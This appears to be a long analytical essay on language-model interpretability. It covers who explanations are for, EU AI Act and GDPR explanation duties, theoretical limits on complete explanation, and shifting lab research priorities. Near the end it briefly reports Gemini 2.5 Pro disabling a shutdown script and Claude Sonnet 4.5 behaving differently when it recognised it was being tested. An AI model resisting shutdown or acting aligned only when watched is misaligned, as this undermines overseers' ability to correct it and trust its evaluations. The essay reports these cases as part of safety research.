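The DeepSeek-R1 texts that people found hardest to interpret were the best training material for most of the small models that Bhambri and colleagues tested. This is the nearest thing so far to a reversal between people and models. It supports the audience-relative thesis only indirectly, because training on a text differs from understanding the model that wrote it.

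### Models that teach their users

If different people need different explanations, a model could adapt its explanation to each of them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should actively help its user understand it over a long conversation, keeping track of what the user knows and misunderstands. They imagine, for example, a chess program that works out what a player already knows, then sets puzzles to teach a strategy that no human has discovered.

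They admit several problems:

- A deceptive model could mislead its user, so they recommend direct inspection of a model's workings for high-stakes safety questions.
- A conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and may miss important behaviours.
- The user's replies shape the explanation, which makes experiments hard to control or repeat.
- Other people can't examine a private conversation as they can a published diagram, although the model could write a summary at the end.
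- Models often don't know why they behave as they do.

The last problem seems the most serious, because even a model that gives honest and patient explanations can't explain what it has no information about. Kim and colleagues suggest that a researcher could investigate the model with the model's help. The researcher might change the model's activations during the conversation and compare the model's description of the change with the change's measured effect.

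They also suggest judging the method by whether users can predict the model's behaviour in new cases. This matters because a teacher that adapts to its user might be especially good at making the user feel confident. To save money during development, they would use language models as stand-ins for people, but they still want the final evaluation to involve real people. The later results on automated simulatability make using the stand-ins risky.

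### Explanations that only a model can use

Suppose an explanation is too long or strange for any person to follow, but another model can use it to predict what the first model will do. Whether anyone then understands the first model depends partly on what we want understanding for.

One answer is that the second model's understanding counts. Barbiero and colleagues explicitly allow an AI system to be the audience of an explanation. People also benefit from expertise they don't share, as passengers do when they rely on an engineer's knowledge of an aircraft. A list of the neurons involved in one token of a large model can be longer than a person could read in a month, but another model could read it much faster. If that model predicted failures that nobody else had foreseen, people could check whether those failures happened without following its reasoning.

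One can also argue that explaining a model to a second language model doesn't make the first interpretable, because the second is just as hard to inspect. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability in terms of explaining something to a human. Kim and colleagues value human understanding partly for its own sake, because they want people to keep up with increasingly capable models. Even if the second model predicts the first model's behavior well, it might not have understood the explanation, since the predictors that Poché and colleagues tested could often do well without one.

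A language model can be interpretable to another model but not to people, so different answers about whether it is interpretable can both be right if each names its audience. For an automatic warning system, an explanation that only another model can use may be enough, if people have tested that other model's predictions on new cases and compared them with the predictions it makes without the explanation. But a person who wants to challenge a model's decision needs an explanation that they, or someone acting for them, can understand and dispute.

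## What European law requires to be explained, and to whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, lets people in the EU demand an explanation of some automated decisions about them. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties to explain certain AI systems to the authorities that supervise them, the organisations that use them and the people they affect. Each audience is entitled to different information, so a company may have to write several explanations of the same system.

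### When a language model falls under the AI Act

The duties to explain apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a language model falls under them usually depends on what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) says include systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". Natural persons are human beings, so this category doesn't cover loans to companies. A system that uses a language model to assess people applying for loans is high-risk, and the law firm William Fry notes that this is true whatever else the system can do. Using the same model to draft a bank's newsletters doesn't make it high-risk.

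Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which were already in force when the European Commission proposed amending the Act. Most of the Act's other rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission (2026) had announced. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start then too, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late.

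| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the affected person's right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The affected person's right has no practical effect yet. It covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and a 2025 working paper by the Council of the EU pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

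Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system rather than individual copies, so a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones, and people assessed with them may have no right to an explanation under the Act. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would plausibly count as a significant change, but the amendments don't say so.

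### What the Act requires for each audience

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which puts it on the market or into service, from its deployer, which uses it. *Annex IV* sets out what authorities must receive, *Article 13* and *Article 14* cover deployers and their staff, and *Article 86* covers the people affected, according to the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of these four provisions.

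The provider's technical documentation must let authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. Under Annex IV, it must describe the system's "general logic", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and how relevant its parameters are. A provider that builds on another company's pre-trained model must describe how it used or modified that model. The documentation must also include signed test reports and the system's accuracy for the groups of people it will assess.

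"General logic" could mean the design, such as what information goes into the model and how its output becomes a recommendation, or it could mean the algorithm that the model learned in training. A provider can write down the design, but nobody can yet write down the whole learned algorithm of a large language model. The neighbouring items in the list concern design choices and trade-offs, so they fit better with the design reading. If the term means the learned algorithm, providers might use circuits as evidence, although *Explanation Multiplicity* found that defensible analyses of one behaviour often produced conflicting statements.

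Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so the law treats transparency as varying in kind and degree. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". "Complete" presumably means covering everything deployers need, because a complete account of a language model could not be concise. The instructions must also state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, "where applicable", any technical features that help explain its output. That qualification leaves it unclear whether every system must have such features.

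Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets an affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention the model's inner workings. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the GDPR often provides it.

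### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with significant effects on them is based solely on automated processing. A company can't necessarily avoid this duty by leaving the final decision to someone else. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

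The CJEU considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more.

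An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. By then there were signs that the company's information was also wrong. It showed CK as having very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each of her details, and the ranges within which different details would receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

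The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. However complex the process, the explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the actual result differed from the one she had received, the company also had to explain the difference.

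The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Zhou and Danks recommend the same kind of explanation for people affected by a decision.

An auditor checking CK's score would probably learn more from the formula than from a plain summary, but the CJEU considered the formula inadequate for CK. Such a reversal between audiences would support the audience-relative thesis. However, it rests on a legal judgement about what people can understand, and nobody tested which explanation CK or an auditor understood better.

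The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see, so Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. A person may receive only part of the information, while an authority that has seen all of it can check whether the explanation is accurate.

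### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose that in 2028 a bank starts using a newly released system built on a language model. The system reads loan applications and bank statements, then recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer makes the decision. The software company that sells the system is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

| Audience | What the law entitles it to | Evidence that could support it |
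|---|---|---|
| Supervising authority | An account of the design, general logic, tests and risks | Design records, error rates for different groups, and tests that change one detail of an application at a time |
| Loan officers | The system's accuracy and limits, and the means to interpret and override its recommendations | Error rates on past applications, and experiments on whether officers catch wrong recommendations |
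| Applicant | Which data the system used, its role and the main reasons for the refusal | Repeated runs of the applicant's own case with some of the data changed |

Which law gives the applicant these rights depends on how the officer uses the recommendation. If the officer nearly always follows it, the bank probably "draws strongly" on it, and the GDPR right applies. If the officer weighs it against other evidence and sometimes rejects it, the decision may not count as automated, but Article 86 can still apply. The applicant would then learn the main elements of the decision and how the officer used the recommendation.

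Most of the evidence in the table comes from testing the system's behaviour, which doesn't require understanding the model's internals. Internal evidence could still help the provider or the authority decide what to test. For example, a probe might reveal that the model's activations encode an applicant's nationality, inferred from their name. This wouldn't prove that nationality affects the recommendations, but changing the name on otherwise identical applications would test that directly.

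The bank could give loan officers the model's written reasoning, but this may leave out what determined the recommendation, as the hint experiments showed. A persuasive text could also increase automation bias by raising the officers' confidence more than their accuracy, as explanations did in Hong and Roth's study. The bank would therefore need to test whether officers who read the reasoning reject more of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones.

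The bank might instead turn a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-assessment system itself. It could then become the provider and have to document a model it can't inspect. Under the amended Act, the chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give the bank technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. A company that supplies only the underlying model must agree in writing what information and access it will provide, even if the model is a general-purpose one released under an open-source licence.

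### True explanations that mislead

One objection to fitting explanations to their audience is that the result can be uninformative. A bank might tell the applicant that an AI system analysed their finances and that the main element of the decision was insufficient creditworthiness. This is clear, concise and possibly true, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

An explanation can also be specific and accurate yet still mislead. Suppose the bank reruns the refused application 100 times in each of three versions, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. These figures are invented:

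| Version of the application | Refusals recommended in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted, with debt repayments of €700 a month | 96 |
| Repayments of €450 a month, nothing else changed | 8 |
| Address in another part of the city, nothing else changed | 15 |

The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the system would probably have recommended approval if the repayments had been €450. The applicant would conclude that debt was the problem and not suspect that the address mattered almost as much. The software company, the bank and the officer might have missed this too if they had relied on the model's written reasoning and it mentioned only the debt.

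The law requires explanations to be accurate as well as clear. Under the GDPR, the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the system used, so an explanation that leaves out the address would not be enough. Nor would one that doesn't match the procedure "actually applied", however easy it is to read. The instructions for deployers must be correct, and the 2026 amendments provide for fines if a company answers a request from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office can also order access to a system. It would supervise the software company in the example if that company had also developed the language model, while national authorities would remain responsible for the bank.

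This answers the objection as far as the law's aims go, but an applicant can't easily detect a false or partial explanation. The applicant has only one decision and can't rerun the system with a different address. An authority with access can, which is a good reason to give it more than the applicant receives. Article 86 is also less explicit than the GDPR judgment, since it requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't mention accuracy. Courts could still reasonably hold that a false explanation isn't meaningful.

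It is less clear what accuracy requires when the procedure is a language model's computation. If the "procedure and principles actually applied" include the learned algorithm, no bank could currently explain them in full, and the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. If the phrase means which data affected the result and how, a bank can find out much of this by experiment. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data supports the second reading, at least for credit scoring. On that reading, a bank could meet its duty to the applicant even if nobody knew how the model had reached its recommendation.

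## What complete understanding of a model would require

People who call language models black boxes often want something much more demanding than European law does: complete understanding of the whole model. That could mean at least four things:

| Meaning of "complete" | What someone would have | What they might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Every part described | A correct description of each neuron, feature or attention head | How the parts combine |
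| Every output predicted | The model's output for any input | The process that produces it |
| Every behaviour explained at a useful level | A correct general account of each thing the model does | Rare exceptions |
| No dangerous property missed | Assurance that the model has none of the faults on a list | How the model does harmless things, and any danger not on the list |

An explanation can meet the standard for parts, for outputs or for behaviours without meeting the other two.

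### Parts, outputs and behaviours

Correct descriptions of a network's parts don't determine what the network does, because that also depends on how their outputs are combined. Suppose one part outputs 1 when at least one of A and B is true, and another outputs 1 only when both are true. If the last step subtracts the second output from the first, the network computes exclusive or, but if it adds them, the network counts how many of A and B are true.

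In a large model, some descriptions will also be wrong. If a behaviour needs 100 parts and each description has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 5%:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

To have a 95% chance of getting 100 descriptions all right, each would need to be right about 99.95% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and a slightly wrong description may do little harm, so this only illustrates how errors add up. But it shows how many behaviours could remain unexplained even if most neuron poles have one main function, as Cammarata estimates.

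The number of parts to describe is also unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

Predicting every output is easy for anyone who has the model's files, because they can run a second copy. This explains nothing. A simpler stand-in might teach them more, but small errors add up here too. If a stand-in picks the same next token as the model 99.9% of the time, its chance of reproducing a 1,000-token answer exactly is about 37%:

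0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

This assumes that errors are independent and that both programs always pick the most likely token. The figure also counts all differences equally, although replacing "big" with "large" hardly matters and leaving out "not" can reverse the answer.

A useful explanation of a behaviour can leave out most parts of the model and fail to predict some outputs. For example, someone could know that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base 10 and then converts the result, without knowing what every neuron contributes or which sums the model will get wrong.

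Such an explanation can also miss a danger. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in ten million, testers who try 100,000 random prompts have a 99% chance of never seeing it happen, but it will happen about 100 times in a service that answers a billion prompts. Even someone with a perfect copy of the model would find the problem only by trying a prompt that triggers it.

Ruling out a particular danger may take much less than complete understanding. If a program that reviews applications can output only "approve" or "refuse", it can't give anyone instructions for making a weapon, however it works inside. It could still discriminate against applicants, so ruling out one danger doesn't rule out others.

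### Guarantees for inputs that nobody has tried

Testing can't rule out a rare fault in a model that can write anything. Ruling one out would take a proof that covers inputs nobody has tried. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) attempt a limited proof of this kind for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a model.

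Tests on ordinary text aren't enough. In one example, the most active features on a request concern cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording that keeps the meaning, the most active features concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would block the first version and allow the second.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap for the GPT-2 autoencoder was 0.27 in the worst layer, meaning the two sets shared eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. The overlap was higher for GPT-2's transcoders, at 0.70 in the worst layer after a one-word change.

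Ladner and Althoff then used software that proves limits on a network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs. For a transcoder, the software looks for a number δ such that, for every vector h in the region,

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

Here MLP(h) is the output of the model's feed-forward network and TC(h) is the transcoder's. The formula means that matching entries in the two output vectors differ by at most δ. The region contains the activations for reworded versions of a sentence and everything between them.

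Retraining an autoencoder in one layer of GPT-2 with this limit in mind reduced the proven error by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20 under rewording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next token changed after 21% of one-word substitutions.

The proof covers one layer at a time, and only for inputs close to one sentence at a time, because the software can't yet track a region of inputs through a whole language model. It is also about whether the stand-in matches the model, not whether the model is safe.

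### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Other researchers have tried to prove that complete explanations are impossible. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that people can use in its place. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is:

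If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the choice of computer. To prove the theorem, suppose that f and g agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. K(f) therefore can't be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It guarantees one error, which need not be large or important. For example, a model might tell whether a number of up to 1,000 digits is odd or even, but give the wrong answer for one number chosen at random. Specifying that number takes about 3,300 bits, so the rule "look at the last digit" is much simpler than the model. The rule differs from the model, as the theorem guarantees, but only on one number in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

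The theorem applies equally whether that one exception is trivial or is a secret password that switches off a safety check. Rao also derives a minimum for the worst error, but it is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model's outputs are probabilities rounded to four decimal places, the minimum is 0.0001. Rao argues that the average error must be above zero too, but the argument fails if the exceptions are inputs that never occur.

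Another of Rao's results, about large errors, is wrong as stated. It implies that if a model answers 2²⁰ (about a million) yes/no questions at random, almost any explanation much shorter than the full list of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of them. But an explanation could list the first 60% of the answers, which takes about 629,000 bits, and give "no" for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the total. Rao's proof does work for explanations shorter than about 189,000 bits, so a weaker version of the result holds. It has little bearing on language models, though, because they learn from text that is full of patterns.

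### Why a short description may explain nothing

Rao also counts a function as interpretable if its shortest program is short enough, but a short program may not explain how the function works. For example, a few pages of code can generate every sum modulo 113, set the random starting weights and train a network to compute the sums. On a computer that always rounds numbers in the same way, this code completely determines the trained network. Yet someone who read it before 2023 would have learned nothing about circles, frequencies or how the neurons work. Running it would only have given them the network they were trying to explain.

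The training recipe for a large language model is long because it includes an enormous body of text. Knowing the recipe can explain why the model has certain abilities, but not necessarily how it uses them.

A very long description can also be useful. For example, people can follow one prediction of the decision tree with 10,000 leaves without reading the rest of the tree. Rao similarly argues that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model. People might therefore understand any output they asked about without being able to keep the whole explanation in mind.

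### Stronger claims from 2026

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four things can't all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is readable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They avoid equating shortness with understanding. They assume only that a readable explanation must be short, not that every short explanation is readable. Their main result, leaving out small terms, is an inequality:

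length of the explanation + bits needed to encode the right answer ≥ complexity of the right answer

The second and third terms are averages over questions and their right answers. The number of bits needed to encode the right answer measures how well the model performs. If the model gives that answer a probability of 1/8, encoding it takes 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question.

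The inequality follows from data compression. A computer can use a completely faithful explanation to calculate the model's probabilities, and a short code can then pick out the right answer. The explanation and the code form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

This limit is weaker than it seems for ordinary conversations. An answer's complexity can't be much more than its length, since a program can just print the answer. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation of any one such answer to be much longer than 500 words, which most people can read.

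We get a stronger limit by treating thousands of questions as one long input, because a single explanation has to work for all of them. Nobody could fit the answers to thousands of unrelated factual questions into a paragraph, so it seems right to conclude that no short explanation can reproduce everything a knowledgeable model would say.

Suzuki and Wang set a very demanding standard of faithfulness, requiring an explanation to yield the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. None of the circuits, features or neuron descriptions that researchers have published for language models comes close to meeting it, and most were not meant to. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

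Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further:

1. If people could fully explain a language model, a set of readable rules would describe everything it does.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied rules collected from human experts.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
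4. Therefore no such set of rules exists, and the valuable abilities are the ones that rules can't capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The programs that failed contained rules that experts could state in interviews. Their failure shows that experts can't put everything they know into words, but it doesn't rule out finding more rules by studying a trained network. For example, researchers discovered a readable algorithm for modular addition, the circle method, inside a network.

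Cheng replies that the difficulty is one of principle, because separate if–then rules can't capture variables that depend on one another continuously. In an ancient Chinese story, for example, a cook's best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones, the force of the blade and much else, and each of these affects the others. Cheng may be right about if–then rules, but equations routinely describe such variables. The equations for planetary motion are readable, although every planet's path depends on all the others.

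Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model can't explain itself. The theorem is about which statements a formal system of arithmetic can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from describing itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can give people a *useful* account of itself.

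Even if some ability had no readable explanation, other valuable abilities might still have one. For instance, researchers have partly explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls a state capital, which is a useful ability.

### Simplifications that are known to be false

In all these arguments, a difference between an explanation and the model counts as a failure. Philosophers of science have pointed out that scientists routinely use simplifications they know to be false to understand things. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but it still helps people understand why a sealed container of gas may burst when heated.

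Philosophers disagree about why a simplified, partly false account can help us understand a system. Catherine Elgin argues that a falsehood can be part of what we understand, because it draws attention to features the real system shares with the simplified one. Michael Strevens argues that a good simplification misrepresents only factors that make no difference to what we want to explain.

Interpretability researchers can test whether an explanation meets Strevens's condition by removing what the explanation leaves out and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The first account of modular addition did well on this test, because the network didn't need the activity that the account left out. The account was a good simplification of how that network got its answers, even though later researchers had to correct its description of the neurons.

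The same simplification can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Someone studying how a model usually answers medical questions can ignore an odd response to one rare phrase, but someone checking whether the model is safe can't, because that response may be what they are looking for. The ideal gas law is also a simplification, but engineers know roughly when it stops working, such as at very high pressure. Explanations of language models seldom come with similar information about when they fail.

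### What researchers should aim for

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that complete mechanistic explanation is the wrong aim. A model whose weights fill terabytes, they say, is unlikely to have an explanation that fits in a paragraph. If it had one, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Any summary short enough to grasp will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

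Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to years of disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's behaviour less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for instance to make a model more honest.

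Their argument is convincing against a one-paragraph account of a whole model. But the point about unusual cases applies to their own approach too, because a single pattern that represents honesty is also a summary and may fail in rare situations. The comparison with weather also only partly supports their argument. Traditional forecasting programs ignore individual molecules, but they use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves, which is a mechanistic explanation at a larger scale.

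In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now starts with a practical safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's announcement, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They learned something important about the model even though most of its workings remained unexplained.

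Some simple methods don't use a model's activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the Google DeepMind team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added a sentence to give shutdown priority, and the model then always complied.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda now thinks it would help to detect, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model is using, alongside other safety methods. How much this would help depends on what the method misses. If it misses concepts at random, it will almost certainly detect a harmful plan that takes 20 steps during at least one of them. If it always misses the same concepts and the plan is one of them,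 it will miss the plan no matter how many steps the plan takes.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new strategy, argues that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks favours whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk, but the Google DeepMind team allows for tasks that test understanding directly, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

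Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for continuing to pursue full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves nobody able to explain why if the fix later fails. Understanding the mechanism would help researchers predict when a safety method might stop working, including in future models with different designs.

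Gao cites models trained to have very few connections as evidence of progress. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. But the researchers trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the result doesn't show that anyone can simplify an existing model to the same degree. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

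One reader replied to Gao that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and that looking up one answer at a time doesn't avoid the problem. To be certain about a single answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change it. This is difficult because other parts of a model can compensate for a change, as when backup heads in GPT-2 take over from ablated ones. The objection is strong if the aim is certainty but weaker if the aim is an explanation more reliable than today's, as the reader partly accepts.

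*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, calls incomplete explanations and the difficulty of studying large models "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That seems right for explaining particular behaviours at a useful level, but it is too optimistic if complete understanding means a short text from which people could predict everything a model will output.

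Amodei's goals from April 2025 combine two of these standards. He describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, comparable to an MRI scan of a brain, and bets that a reliable version for diagnosing problems will exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That doesn't require a description of every part, and Amodei says progress is not all-or-nothing.

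As of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from pursuing full understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Such work includes looking for misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and investigating the causes of real incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

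The new priorities are closer to the 2027 goal than to the complete scan. It is hard to say whether Anthropic will reach that goal, because measuring "most model problems" requires a full list of a model's problems, which nobody has. Researchers can get around this by planting faults and asking colleagues to find them. Amodei describes one such exercise, in which several teams succeeded and some made good use of interpretability tools. A high success rate on planted faults would be encouraging, but faults that arise by accident during training may be harder to find.

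## One concept with several parameters, or several concepts

Researchers who want to reverse-engineer a whole model and researchers who look for planted faults both call their work interpretability. They may be pursuing one thing to different degrees, or different things that share a name. The table lists eight of the cases so far in the same form.

| Case | Target | Method | Audience | Measure of degree | Result |
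|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Whole network | Fitting formulas and removing frequencies | Specialists | Share of variation in output scores explained | 95%, with the neurons' role still unclear |
| XOR | Whole network | Listing circuits and testing two formulas | Specialists | Number of explanations that pass the tests | 45,702 |
| Indirect objects in GPT-2 | One behaviour | Automated circuit search with varied settings | Specialists and regulators | How often two analyses disagree | 73.2%, or 27.5% at equal circuit size |
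| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One output at a time | Attribution graphs | Specialists | Researchers' own satisfaction | About a quarter of prompts |
| Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Single neurons | Written descriptions | A judge model | Share of repairable damage that simulation repairs | 73% |
| Written reasoning | One answer | Hint test | Anyone who reads the language | Share of texts that acknowledge the hint | 69.7% |
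| GPT-4's explanations | Answers to related questions | Reading the model's own explanation | 28 participants | Accuracy of people's predictions | 61.4% without, 63.4% with |
| Austrian credit score | One decision | Account of the data and procedure | The customer | Whether a court finds it concise and intelligible | A formula alone would fail |

Each case uses a different measure, so nobody can rank the eight from least to most interpretable. The 95% for modular addition can't be compared with the 73% for neurons, because the first is a share of variation and the second is the share of damage repaired.

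A single case can also score high on one measure of interpretability and low on another. GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. A model's written reasoning can be perfectly readable and still leave out the hint that determined the answer. Someone could predict every output without explaining any of them, or describe every neuron without learning what the neurons do together. If these all measured one quantity, they should usually rise and fall together, as the readings of mercury and digital thermometers do.

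This is good evidence against a single scale of interpretability but weaker evidence against a single concept, since many ordinary words cover more than one scale.

### Words that are relative but not ambiguous

One argument holds that the word "interpretable" has no single sense because whether a model is interpretable depends on the audience, the target and the method. Zhou and Danks reason similarly when they infer several notions of intelligibility from the different needs of engineers, users and people affected by decisions.

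The word "tall" shows that the inference is invalid. A height of 150 cm is tall for an eight-year-old and short for an adult, and tallness has no exact threshold. Yet "tall" means the same thing in both cases, roughly "of more than the usual height for the group in question".

The word "feature" is ambiguous in interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property that this direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. "The feature is a list of 4,096 numbers and carries traffic into San Francisco" sounds wrong because "the feature" has to mean two things at once. "The child is tall, and so is the lighthouse" sounds normal because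 "tall" has one meaning, even though the standard for being tall differs. Researchers also use "simulatable" and "faithful" in two senses each, and a sentence that needs both senses of either word at once sounds wrong too.

"Tall" is an easy case, though, because height is a single dimension. Changing the comparison group can change who counts as tall, but not which of two people is taller. With interpretability, the order itself can change. In Young's comparison of reasoning models, one model fell from first place to seventh when the scoring method changed.

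City size is a closer comparison. Jacksonville, Florida, is larger than New York City by area but much smaller by population. Most people would ask which kind of size matters for their purpose rather than conclude that "large" has two unrelated meanings.

So the argument from relativity fails, but that doesn't prove that interpretability is one concept. Area and population both count as size because each is a way for there to be more of a city. Someone who thinks interpretability is one concept likewise has to say what an attribution graph for specialists and a letter to a refused customer have in common.

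### One true decomposition

Perhaps the common element lies inside the network. Williams and colleagues quote researchers who describe their goal as finding "ground truth network features" or "carving neural networks at their joints". If a network had one correct set of parts, its interpretability might depend only on the network, for example on how simple those parts and their connections are. All the methods in the table would then be better or worse ways of finding the same thing.

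Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most developed argument for a unique explanation inside each network. They call this explanation the ur-explanation, an idealised account of how the structures a network has learned produce its behaviour. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. Physics has accurately predicted things nobody had yet observed, which would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth.

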